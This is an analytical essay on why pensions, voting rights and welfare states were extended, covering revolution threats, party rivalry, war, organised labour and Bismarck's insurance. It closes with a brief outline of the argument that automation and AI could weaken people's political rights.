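About four in five Americans over 65 do no paid work, yet they have a stronger claim on public money than most people of working age. Poverty among older Americans fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 10 per cent in the mid-1990s, largely because Social Security pensions became more generous.

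Children, like retired people, do not work, but employers will need many of them later. Children also cannot vote. The demographer Samuel Preston pointed out in 1984 that the poverty rate among older Americans fell from 24 per cent in 1970 to 15 per cent in 1982, while the rate among children under 14 rose from 16 to 23 per cent. He gave several reasons, including changes in families. Another was that older people could vote for their own benefits, with support from younger adults who had ageing parents. If people were protected mainly because employers would need them later, children should have fared better.

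Pensions also make pensioners more politically active. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security gave older Americans, especially poorer ones, the means and a reason to take part in politics. She also found that they contacted Congress in large numbers when cuts threatened the programme. British pensioners have shown similar strength. In 2024 the government withdrew a winter heating payment from about 10 million of them, then restored it to most in 2025 after a public backlash.

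But votes may not explain why pensions exist. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures spent similar shares of national income on pensions. The finding is less informative about how secure the pensions are or who gets them, since a dictatorship can spend heavily on retired soldiers and officials while leaving others with nothing.

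The law also protects pensioners, though more strongly in some countries than in others. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security contributions for 19 years before the United States deported him in 1956 because he had once belonged to the Communist Party. The government stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, ruling that contributions did not give workers a contractual right to benefits. Congress can therefore cut Social Security pensions by changing the law, and the main obstacle is political. Germany's constitutional court has treated pension claims as a form of property since 1980, which makes them harder to remove but does not rule out cuts.

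Neither votes nor courts can guarantee a pension if the state cannot pay. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it depended on loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. Most public pension systems rely on taxes from current workers. If machines did nearly all the work, governments would have to tax the machines' owners, who would have less reason than today's workers to expect to need a public pension.

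## Why elites extended the vote

Pensioners can defend their incomes by voting, but people without a vote have to get it from those in power. In Britain this took almost a century. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of men who could vote at about 12 per cent before the Reform Act of 1832 and 17 per cent after it. The share rose to 33 per cent with the 1867 act and about 55 per cent with the 1884 act. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to all men and to most women aged 30 or over. Each reform made it easier for poorer people to tax people like the members of Parliament who passed it, so it is not obvious why they did.

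### Why a promise was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites shared power because they feared revolution. Rulers facing a revolt would rather hand out money than votes. But people can usually threaten a revolt only at unusual moments, such as after a lost war or during a slump. Once the moment has passed, rulers can take the money back, and people know this. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets poorer people set taxes themselves even when they may no longer be able to threaten a revolt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited this work when it awarded that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson.

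Oddly, the theory implies that rulers could keep power if the poor could threaten revolt almost every year, because rulers would then have to keep paying and people could believe their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's rulers, who faced the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance in the 1880s without giving up control of the government. All German men could already vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. Germany therefore fits the theory only if democracy means real power and not just the right to vote.

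Small concessions may also fail because they reveal weakness. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in *Democratization or Repression?* (1999) that this is why Argentina's landowners chose full democratisation in 1912 instead of giving the vote only to the middle classes who led the protests.

### Repress, promise or share power

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) adds repression, which the 2000 model leaves out. In a simplified version of the book's model, let *Y* be a poor person's income now, *R* the income she could expect after a revolt and *D* her income under democracy. The chance that the rich will keep a promise is *p*. Each rich person would lose *K* from repression, *L* from democracy and, on average, *M* from the smallest promise that would prevent a revolt.

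| Condition | What the rich do |
|---|---|
| *R* ≤ *Y* | Nothing, because revolt would not pay |
| *R* > *Y*, and *Y* + *p*(*D* − *Y*) ≥ *R* | Promise money if *M* ≤ *K*, otherwise repress |
| *R* > *Y*, and *Y* + *p*(*D* − *Y*) < *R* | Extend the vote if *L* ≤ *K* and *D* ≥ *R*, otherwise repress |

Suppose a society has 10 rich people with £55 a year each and 90 poor people with £5 each. A revolt would destroy just over half of everyone's income, leaving the rich with nothing and the poor with the remaining £495, or £5.50 each. Under democracy, voters would set a tax of 20 per cent and share the proceeds equally among everyone. A poor person would then have £6 and a rich person £46, which is £9 less than before.

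If people see only a one in five chance that the rich will keep their word, a promise of the same tax is worth £5.20 to a poor person. That is less than she could get from a revolt, so the rich must either share power or use force. The table shows different costs for each.

| Chance that the rich keep a promise | Tax that voters would set | Cost of democracy to a rich person | Cost of repression to a rich person | Choice |
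|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | £9 | £12 | Extend the vote |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | £9 | £5 | Repress |
| 1 in 5 | 40% | £18 | £12 | Repress |
| 4 in 5 | 20% | £9 | £12 | Promise money |

In the last row, the rich can prevent a revolt and keep power by promising a tax of 12.5 per cent, because people believe the promise. The tax costs each rich person £4.50 on average.

Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality. In their model, the poor in a fairly equal society have little to gain from revolt, so the rich can ignore them. In a very unequal society, voters would tax so heavily that the rich would rather use force. The success of force depends on whether soldiers obey. In 1989 Chinese troops crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, but the Romanian army changed sides and the government fell.

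### Revolts and strikes

The threat in this theory is revolt, not the withdrawal of labour. In the 2000 model everyone lives off their own skills and property and nobody works for anyone else, so the rich would lose nothing if the poor stopped working. The theory even suggests that the threat may be greatest when employers need the fewest workers, because slumps cause both unemployment and unrest. In 1830 English farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. These "Swing riots" helped to frighten Parliament before the first Reform Act, although many of the counties involved had more labourers than farmers wanted.

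Strikes strengthen the threat of revolt when they make repression harder, because soldiers can clear a square more easily than they can run a railway. A strike also shows people how many others are willing to act. In 1905, a general strike stopped transport and much of industry in Finland, then part of the Russian Empire. The tsar, who had just lost a war with Japan and faced revolts elsewhere, agreed to reform, and in 1906 Finland adopted a parliament elected by all adults, including women.

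The wider evidence on strikes is less clear. Wonik Kim's study of twelve western European countries found that strikes and suffrage reforms tended to occur together after 1880. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) reports that this pattern does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that affected all of them at once.

### A test using other countries' revolutions

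The threat of revolution is hard to measure because no revolution occurs if the government makes concessions in time. Aidt and Jensen therefore looked at revolutions abroad. News of one could encourage protesters and alarm rulers in another country, even if nothing had yet happened there. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised reform as revolution spread across central Europe and crowds gathered outside his palace.

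Aidt and Jensen identified 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. An event counted only if at least two armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. The main tests used the 16 largest events, and some of these tests gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a similar language. Aidt and Jensen tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries, and the dates of suffrage reforms in up to 21 countries.

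One more revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men with the vote in an average country, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform that year. Reforms were rare, so the absolute increase was small. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, a revolution abroad would raise it to about 7 per cent. The effect was stronger close to the revolution and weaker in more unequal countries, as the theory predicts. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* mentions a similar link between unrest and reform in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007.

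Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen controlled for shocks common to all countries and for the number of prominent liberal writers from each country, and the result held. They could not rule out that revolutions abroad instead gave reformers within the elite a better argument against their colleagues. Income, schooling and the growth of towns mostly failed to predict reform, which counts against the idea that countries extended the vote simply because industry needed more workers.

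### Britain's divided elite

When Earl Grey introduced the first reform bill in 1831, he told Parliament his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Britain had seen years of unrest, and France had just overthrown its king. The 1832 act mostly enfranchised middle-class men and left out the labourers who had rioted. This could still reduce the danger, because a revolution needed leaders and many of the likely ones were middle-class.

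Aidt and Franck studied the 1832 reform constituency by constituency. Violence affected the 1831 general election, which elected the Parliament that passed the act. Meetings, demonstrations and petitions influenced how MPs voted on the bill, but violence did not. Fear of disorder seems to have mattered, though partly through its effect on people who could already vote.

By 1867 party rivalry was just as visible. A Liberal reform bill failed in 1866, crowds broke into Hyde Park that July, and a slump increased hardship. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Commons for a minority Conservative government, then passed a more radical bill than the one his party had helped to defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he did it to win votes, because the act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, where Conservatives were strongest. The Conservatives lost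 the 1868 election. That defeat does not rule out that Disraeli hoped to win votes, but the details of the act suggest that both parties expected some reform and were fighting over its terms.

Basu and colleagues used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted to enfranchise a share more than 50 percentage points higher than comparable Conservatives did. The share was 10 to 20 points lower for MPs from very unequal constituencies than for MPs from very equal ones. A threat of revolt against the whole elite cannot explain such a large gap between the parties. Liberals expected to win many of the new voters, provided that reform did not drive away existing ones.

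Elites could also gain from reform when they faced no threat. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a larger electorate pushes politicians to offer public services in place of personal favours. Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A sewer costing the whole sum would be worth £12 to each resident, but a candidate can win by giving almost £20 each to 51 voters. With 1,000 voters, a bare majority would get less than £2 each, so the candidate who offers the sewer wins. The original 100 voters then get £12 each, up from an average of £10.

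The argument fits Victorian towns, which badly needed clean water and drains. But Basu and colleagues think it reverses cause and effect, since elites may have given new groups the vote for other reasons, with better services as a result. The argument also does not easily explain why so many continental governments conceded the vote in 1848 and 1918, during or just after revolutions.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasise a different division, between landed rulers and newly rich merchants and industrialists. In their account, the newly rich wanted a share of power to stop the rulers from taking their wealth. Ansell and Samuels therefore expect industrial inequality to encourage democracy, because it means new groups have wealth to protect. That prediction contradicts the finding that MPs from unequal constituencies resisted reform. Their account fits 1832, when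 many northern manufacturers wanted seats for their towns, better than 1884, when most of the new voters were workers.

Studies also disagree about how much voters gained financially. Przeworski cites two that found little sign of redistribution or larger government after franchise extensions, while Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* finds that public spending per person tended to be higher. If reform changed taxes very little, elites may have had less to fear from it than the theory assumes.

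### Organised workers and their allies

Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens gave workers a more active part in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992). They compared Europe and the Americas and concluded that organised workers were the most consistent supporters of full democracy, and that large landowners who depended on cheap, tightly controlled labour were its most consistent opponents. The middle classes often wanted the vote for themselves and then sided with whichever group suited them. Industrialisation helped because it brought workers together and weakened landowners, but workers were rarely strong enough to win alone.

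Belgium illustrates both the strength of organised workers and its limits. When Parliament rejected universal male suffrage in April 1893, the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within about a week, Parliament gave every man a vote, but gave extra votes to men with property or education. In 1902 the party called another strike to end the extra votes. The governing Catholic party had a secure majority and refused, soldiers killed several protesters, and the strike collapsed.

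Swedish workers had better allies. The Liberals and Social Democrats formed a government in 1917 and proposed full male suffrage, but Conservatives blocked it in one chamber of parliament. They gave way late in 1918, after revolution in Germany and large protests at home. Workers' organisation and a parliamentary ally both contributed, but it is hard to imagine reform at that moment without the fear of revolution.

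### The need for soldiers

Governments also needed poor men as soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. They did not test whether army size affected the vote, but much of the spread of male suffrage happened in the age of mass armies. Others have argued that governments had to offer rights in return for military service.

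Aidt and Jensen found some support for this. Being at war was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but it did not reliably predict the timing of major reforms.

Britain in 1918 is the clearest example. About two in five men could not vote before the war, and soldiers could lose their vote by leaving home to fight. Basu and colleagues find that the war led many reluctant MPs, mainly Conservatives, to accept votes for all men. The 1918 act let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and took the vote from many conscientious objectors for five years. But Britain had passed its three earlier reforms without conscription, and Russia had drafted peasants for generations without giving them any vote. Black soldiers' service helped to win the vote in the American South, but could not protect that right once federal support had gone.

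### Women and colonial subjects

If being needed for work brought the vote, women should have had it much sooner. They worked in mills, on farms and in other people's houses, and did most of the unpaid work at home. But according to *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023), about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men by 1914, and women could vote on the same terms as men in only four.

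British politicians praised women's war work, but the 1918 act left most of the women who had done it in the factories without the vote. Women voters had to be at least 30 and meet a property test, either themselves or through their husbands, and many munitions workers were under 30. Women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

The threat of revolt does not explain women's suffrage any better. Suffragettes broke windows and bombed empty buildings, but they did not threaten to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mainly to changing social values, and argue that it met less resistance because it would not shift much money from rich to poor. Politicians' electoral interests help to explain the timing. Dawn Teele argues that women won the vote where they had a strong movement and some politicians expected to gain from women's support at the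 polls. In France, the Chamber of Deputies approved votes for women in 1919, but the Senate blocked the change, partly because anticlerical senators expected women to vote for Catholic parties. French women did not get the vote until 1944. Swiss women had to wait until 1971 because a majority of male voters had to approve the change in a referendum.

Colonial powers needed their subjects as both workers and soldiers. More than a million Indians served Britain overseas in the First World War, but the reforms of 1919 gave the vote to only a few per cent of India's population, for assemblies with limited powers. France recruited heavily in West Africa. In Senegal, people from four coastal towns could already vote and had elected a black deputy, Blaise Diagne. In 1915 and 1916 he secured laws that let the townspeople serve in the regular French army and confirmed their citizenship, while recruits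 from the interior remained subjects.

The Acemoglu–Robinson model can partly explain this. Colonial rulers would have given up a great deal by sharing power, since Indians would have had a large majority in any imperial parliament elected on equal terms. Most British voters also lived far from any revolt. When holding India became too expensive, Britain could leave instead of sharing its own parliament. India adopted universal suffrage for itself after independence.

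### How much depended on work

Boix makes the best case for the importance of work, because he considers what kind of workers employers needed. Nineteenth-century factories relied on unskilled labour, which kept wages low and made elites fear what poor voters might do. Twentieth-century factories needed more people who could read instructions and repair machines. Their wages rose, inequality fell, and universal suffrage became less threatening to the rich. The British and European evidence on inequality supports this argument, but the dates fit less well. France gave all men the vote in 1848, and many other countries had done so by 1919, before most of the rise in wages that Boix describes. His argument may better explain why democracy lasted after 1945, having failed in so many countries between the wars. By his count, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men after the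 First World War, but only 13 did in 1940.

English farm labourers offer a rough test within one country. In 1830 they were dangerous but poorly organised. The government hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the reform that followed did not give labourers the vote. Many farm labourers got the vote in 1884, when farming was in depression and employed fewer people than in 1851. By then they had formed a national union, and the Liberals expected to win their votes.

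Employers' need for labour was therefore not enough to win people the vote, and not always necessary. The threat of revolt is the statistically best-supported explanation for when male suffrage spread, although the need for soldiers probably mattered more in Britain in 1918. Party advantage had more influence on which groups got the vote first, and it explains when women got it better than either revolt or war does. Work still helped indirectly, because factories and mines brought people together, wages paid for unions, and strikes could make repression too expensive. Without work, people could still riot or be useful to a party, but they would have to organise in some other way.

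## Whether workers' bargaining power built the welfare state

Once workers could vote, they could try to elect governments that would give them pensions and insurance. Public social spending in 17 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, averaged 7.9 per cent of GDP in 1960. By 2000 it had reached 17.9 per cent, according to the organisation's *Social spending*. Many social scientists give most of the credit to trade unions and the parties they supported.

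### Power resources theory

In power resources theory, the best-known version of this view, employers' power comes from capital, and one person can own a great deal of it. Workers have mainly their own labour and skills, so most have little power unless they act together. In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) adds that the people most likely to lose a job or get hurt at work usually have the least money to fall back on. They therefore have good reason to form unions and parties that shift decisions about income from the market, where influence depends mostly on money, to politics, where it depends mostly on the number of people involved.

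If the theory is right, benefits should be more generous and cover more people where unions are strong and left parties govern for long periods. Power in Korpi's sense is broader than bargaining power because it includes votes as well as the ability to stop work, so workers could lose one and keep the other.

Total spending is a poor test of whether workers' bargaining power built the welfare state. In *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State*, Esping-Andersen points out that Austria spent heavily on pensions for privileged civil servants. He looked instead at decommodification, meaning how well people could live without selling their labour. Sick pay that replaces most of a wage improves a worker's outside option much more than a small grant for the very poor, even if both cost the state the same.

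On this basis he sorted countries into three groups. Scandinavian states gave generous benefits to nearly everyone. Continental states such as Germany tied benefits to people's occupations and past earnings. Most English-speaking countries helped the poor and left everyone else largely to the market. He did not think workers had won Scandinavia's generous benefits alone, since their parties needed farmers' votes.

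### Comparing countries

The table gives 1945–90 averages for seven of the 18 countries Korpi compared. He does not count the American Democrats as a left party.

| Country | Electoral system | Left parties' share of the vote | Left parties' share of cabinet posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Proportional | 51% | 82% |
| Norway | Proportional | 49% | 74% |
| Australia | Majoritarian | 47% | 34% |
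| New Zealand | Majoritarian | 45% | 38% |
| Germany | Proportional | 38% | 25% |
| Netherlands | Proportional | 35% | 20% |
| United States | Majoritarian | 0% | 0% |

Sweden and Norway fit the theory well. In Australia and New Zealand, Labour parties won almost as many votes as the Norwegian left but held only about half its share of cabinet posts, and benefits there remained more modest. Korpi blames electoral systems that favoured Labour's opponents.

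Germany and the Netherlands are harder to explain because both built generous systems while Christian Democrats led most governments. Korpi argues that these parties competed with socialists for workers' votes and had to accept some limits on employers to win them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because the left then gets credit both when it governs and when it is only a rival.

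Strong unions may also be partly a result of the welfare state. More than 60 per cent of workers in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, as do about 90 per cent in Iceland. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, membership is near or above half only in Norway and in countries where union-linked bodies run unemployment insurance. That insurance gives workers a practical reason to join that has little to do with strikes.

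Older institutions could have produced both strong unions and generous benefits. Iversen and Soskice (2009) trace the differences between countries to the nineteenth century, when firms, craftsmen and farmers cooperated closely in some of them. They argue that these countries later adopted proportional elections, which made centre-left coalitions more likely.

Most research on this question describes differences between countries without isolating their causes. *Between Government and Market* (Kaplan and Naidu, 2024) discusses an exception, a study by Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz that used frost to isolate the effects of emigration from nineteenth-century Sweden. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove people to emigrate to America, especially from places with easy access to a port, and others followed them for decades. Where more people had left, those who stayed were more likely to join unions,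 strike and vote for the Social Democrats, and local governments spent more on welfare. Workers seem to have gained power because they could emigrate, though the study concerns local budgets and not the national programmes that came later.

Kaplan and Naidu also cite a 2024 working paper by Adam Dean on transitions to democracy. Dean found that inequality fell and wages rose when labour organisations had led the transition, but not when business or professional groups had.

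### Bismarck's insurance against socialism

Germany created the first national system of social insurance while its unions were weak and its government was persecuting socialists. In 1878 the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded parliament to ban socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers. He then introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, industrial accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889, hoping to win workers' loyalty to the state. Socialist members of parliament voted against all three laws.

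The design of the system served the same purpose. Korpi describes how different occupations had separate schemes, which employers and workers ran together, so workers had less in common with each other and more with their employers. Bismarck's plan did not stop socialism. The socialist vote rose from about 8 per cent in 1878 to nearly 20 per cent in 1890, and socialists later won control of many sickness funds and gave party activists jobs in them.

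German workers influenced Bismarck's social insurance laws without bargaining for them. Korpi notes that in most European countries socialists had formed a party before the first social insurance law, which suggests that governments were reacting to them. But the governments chose the terms, so Bismarck's reforms are better evidence that elites feared organised workers than that unions could force concessions from them.

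### Did employers want social insurance?

Some employers may have had their own reasons to support social insurance. The political economists Peter Hall, David Soskice and others argue that certain industries need skills of little use elsewhere, and that workers hesitate to learn them without protection. Suppose a general skill pays a steady £100 a week. A specialised skill pays £120 a week in three years out of four, but only £60 in the fourth, when the industry lays people off. The specialised skill pays £105 on average, yet a cautious worker may still prefer the safe £100. If an insurance scheme took £15 a week from her in good years and paid her £45 a week in bad ones, she would have a steady £105 and would learn the skill the industry needs.

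Isabela Mares looked for employers who supported welfare schemes in France and Germany, and Peter Swenson did the same in Sweden and the United States. Both found employers closely involved in reform. Korpi objects that this does not show what employers originally wanted, because an employer who expects to lose may accept a law to avoid a worse one. He distinguishes protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda, from consenters, who accept or amend it later, and antagonists, who go on opposing it.

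Mares's and Swenson's own conclusions support him on this point. Mares found that employers had not put reforms on the agenda, except once, in Germany in the 1880s, and Swenson found that employers had rarely driven them. Before France passed its main social insurance law in 1928, both large and small employers opposed compulsory insurance, and their resistance kept unemployment coverage out of the law.

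Swenson believed that Swedish employers had largely accepted the Social Democrats in the 1930s. Korpi cites archival research that contradicts this. From 1933 to 1953 the heads of Sweden's five largest multinationals belonged to a "Directors' Club" that tried to get the Social Democrats out of office, and business secretly financed the Conservative and Liberal parties. In the 1950s employers joined those parties in opposing an earnings-related public pension, which parliament passed by a single vote in 1959.

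The order in which countries introduced insurance is also hard to reconcile with the argument about skills. If employers had mainly wanted to protect specialised workers, unemployment insurance should have come early. Korpi ranked three programmes by when each European country first introduced them. On average, accident insurance ranked 1.2, sickness insurance 2.2 and unemployment insurance 2.8. Employers disliked unemployment insurance because it let workers hold out for better pay. They accepted accident insurance more easily, partly because rivals with dangerous workplaces then found it harder to undercut them.

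Korpi is more convincing about who started reforms. But his ranking also suggests that employers could delay the programmes they disliked most, so their consent mattered. Paster's *Bringing Power Back In* examines a similar dispute among historians over whether business support for the American reforms of the 1930s was genuine or strategic. Employers could block benefits even more effectively when most of their workers could not vote, as planters' resistance to welfare in the American South shows.

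### War and its costs

Wars gave governments reasons to expand welfare even without pressure from unions. Herbert Obinger and Klaus Petersen, in *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (2017), distinguish between the effects of preparing for a war, fighting it and dealing with its consequences. Before a war, governments wanted healthy recruits. During it, they needed the cooperation of workers and soldiers' families, and afterwards they had to support the people it had harmed. The First World War left more than half a million widows in Germany alone. Wars also led to taxes that governments could keep collecting in peacetime. The number of people paying income tax in Britain roughly tripled during the Second World War.

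The effects of war are hard to separate from those of organised labour. In 1942 William Beveridge, a Liberal, published a plan for national insurance that became a bestseller. The Labour Party won the 1945 election, put much of the plan into law and set up the National Health Service. The war had also helped Labour, since it brought full employment, more union members and Labour ministers in the coalition government.

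War may explain why Britain reformed so quickly, but not why Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars, ended up with more generous benefits. Obinger and Carina Schmitt found that countries that suffered more in the Second World War spent more on welfare in the early postwar period, but that this difference faded.

### Fear of revolution after 1917

After the Russian Revolution of 1917, elites in many countries feared that their workers would follow the Bolsheviks. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) tested whether this fear led to reform. In January 1919 the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky invited selected radical parties and unions to Moscow to found the Communist International, or Comintern. Rasmussen and Knutsen treated an invitation as a sign that elites in that country faced a credible threat. They recorded the legal working week for factory workers, entering 72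 hours where no law set a limit.

The table shows how much shorter the legal working week was in countries with an invited group. Every row except the first controls for income and population.

| Comparison | Difference in the legal working week |
|---|---|
| 87 countries in 1919 | −10.8 hours |
| Changes within countries up to 1925 | −10.8 hours |
| The same, allowing for the share of people in the armed forces | −10.0 hours |
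| The same, allowing for union membership (25 countries) | −13.2 hours |
| Changes within countries up to 1988, allowing for national trends | −7.5 hours |

By 1925, industrial workers in the invited countries had also gained coverage under about 1.5 to 2.7 more welfare programmes, when no country in the data had more than five. The gap in working hours was three hours in 1916, six in 1917 and twelve in 1919. When Rasmussen and Knutsen repeated the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in earlier years, they found no comparable effect. The pattern is less certain outside Europe, where they found no statistically significant effect in one of their tests.

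Trotsky did not invite groups at random. He may have chosen those that were already strong, so the results may partly reflect the strength of the workers' movement rather than only elites' fear of revolution. To address this, Rasmussen and Knutsen used an international declaration that radical socialists had signed in 1915 to predict the invitations, and found an even larger effect. But the signatories may have come from countries with strong labour movements too.

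Norway offers more direct evidence of what elites were thinking. It had stayed neutral in the war, so it had no large army of veterans to repay. In 1918 radicals took over the Labour Party, which then joined the Comintern. Parliament soon approved the eight-hour day unanimously, although employers and politicians had resisted it for decades. A Conservative minister described old-age pensions in 1923 as "policy aimed at the preservation of society".

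By about 1924 the fear had passed. Norway kept the reforms already in effect, but politicians dropped unfinished plans, including one to bring companies into public ownership. This fits the argument that people threatening revolt should want more than promises.

Organised labour and fear of revolution were partly linked causes, because moderate union leaders could point to the radicals and offer themselves as the safer alternative. Rasmussen and Knutsen conclude that the growth of social democratic parties was often not enough to win shorter hours without a revolutionary threat. The threat did not always bring concessions, since the American and Japanese governments responded mainly with repression.

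### Schools that came before the vote

Carvalho includes public education among the services that rich countries created to stave off revolution. Even if he is right about the motive, it does not follow that workers won those services. Agustina Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) compares the spread of primary schooling with the arrival of democracy, using data from 109 countries over 200 years. State-controlled primary schooling typically began about a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to it, and on average democracy did little to raise enrolment.

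Paglayan argues that rulers often wanted schools to teach obedience. After a civil war in Chile in 1859, the central government expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. It was responding to a threat from below, but it tried to change how people behaved rather than meet their demands. Her findings weaken the idea that workers extracted every major public service from reluctant elites. They concern primary schools, though, and left parties may have had more influence over who later got secondary and higher education.

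### Fewer union members, but no less spending

Union membership across the OECD has fallen since the 1980s without a similar decline in public social spending, which suggests that welfare states do not depend directly on strong unions. The share of employees in unions fell from 30 per cent in 1985 to 15 per cent in 2024, and the share covered by collective agreements fell from 47 to about 34 per cent. Public social spending was 20 per cent of GDP in 2019, rose to 23 per cent during the pandemic and was back to about 20.5 per cent in 2022. These spending figures cover more countries than those for 1960 and 2000, so together they do not form a single series.

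The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that welfare programmes create their own defenders. If a government cuts the pensions of a million people by £20 a week and shares the savings among 40 million taxpayers, each pensioner knows whom to blame for the loss, while each taxpayer gains 50p a week and may not notice. Cutting benefits is therefore much riskier for politicians than introducing them, even where the unions that once campaigned for them have become weak.

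Pierson studied two leaders who wanted to reduce the welfare state. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting Social Security for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the proposal 96 to 0. Margaret Thatcher greatly weakened British unions but left the National Health Service largely intact. She had more success selling public housing, where tenants who bought their homes gained from the change.

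Governments still find it difficult to make savings. Global Government Forum's *Government efforts to ‘restore’ public finances are falling short, OECD warns* reports that the OECD found governments most often sought savings in health care, government operations and pensions. Even so, the OECD expected total public spending in the average member country to rise by 0.8 per cent of GDP between 2024 and 2026.

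But spending can rise while benefits become less generous, because ageing populations need more pensions and slumps put more people out of work. Korpi and Joakim Palme therefore measured how much of a worker's wage the state replaced during sickness, unemployment or recovery from an industrial accident. In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization* (2003), they found major cuts in many of the 18 countries they studied between 1975 and 1995. Britain, for example, abolished its earnings-related supplement to unemployment and sickness benefit in 1982. Cuts were less likely when left parties were in government.

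Pierson and Korpi are both partly right because they emphasise different programmes. Almost everyone expects to grow old and need a doctor, so pensions and health care have defenders in every party. Fewer voters expect to be unemployed for long, and unemployed people are less organised, so the unemployed depend more on unions and sympathetic governments. Such governments do not always protect them, however. In 2005 a German government led by Social Democrats sharply reduced support for many of the long-term unemployed.

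Evidence from the United States also suggests that weakening unions can change policy. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties across state borders where only one state had passed a "right-to-work" law, which makes it harder for unions to collect fees. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points, and state policy moved to the right. The pro-union Economic Policy Institute (2026) notes that states with high union membership have all expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and that more of their unemployed residents receive benefits. That is only a correlation, and voters in those states may favour both unions and public benefits.

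Unions now rely heavily on protections they won when they were stronger. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) point out in *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”* that governments can remove these protections. In France fewer than one in ten workers belongs to a union, but the law extends collective agreements to nearly the whole workforce. Swedish unions lost members quickly after a centre-right government raised the cost of belonging to union-linked unemployment funds in 2007. German unions had long opposed a legal minimum wage because they preferred to negotiate wages themselves. By 2015 they could no longer protect many low-paid workers this way, and Germany introduced a legal minimum wage.

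### How much was labour's doing?

Organised labour was not the only cause of the welfare state, since Bismarck's insurance and most early mass schooling came from rulers who wanted to control workers. There is better evidence that left parties with union backing made benefits more generous when they governed for long periods, especially for people who were sick or out of work. The evidence that they widened coverage is weaker. In 1913, seven years before its first Social Democratic government, Sweden passed a pension law covering nearly the whole population. The historian Peter Baldwin gives much of the credit to farmers who did not want to pay for a scheme that left them out.

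Political power also seems to have been the most effective kind. American car workers had strong bargaining power after their victory at Flint, and in 1950 they used it to win pensions and help with health insurance from General Motors. Around the same time, Congress refused to pass President Harry Truman's plan for national health insurance. Private social spending, mainly on pensions and health insurance, came to 12.8 per cent of American GDP in 2021, against an OECD average of 3.5 per cent. An American car worker who lost his job could also lose his health insurance, unlike a Swedish car worker, who was insured by the state.

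## The argument that automation will erode political rights

The Swedish state could insure a car worker who lost his job because most other Swedes were still working and paying taxes. Some writers on AI fear that if machines did nearly all the work, the people in charge would have little reason to insure anyone else, or to let them vote. Their argument has four premises:

1. Elites respect the rights of people whose cooperation they need.
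2. This cooperation consists mainly of work, taxes and armed service.
3. AI and robots could replace all three.
4. They could also make repression cheaper.

If all four are true, most people's rights would weaken once the machines were good enough.

### Who makes the argument

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made an early version of the case in 2021. He pointed out that nearly all states have been dictatorships since states first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and that democracy has been common for only about two centuries. Other trends have lasted as long and then reversed, including the growth of democracy in ancient Greece. Garfinkel also drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when refusing it would be worse for them. Industry made voters less threatening to elites, because a car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate, while increasing the danger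 from crowds, strikes and unwilling conscripts. Automation could reverse both changes, and Garfinkel said he would bet against democracy if he had to bet.

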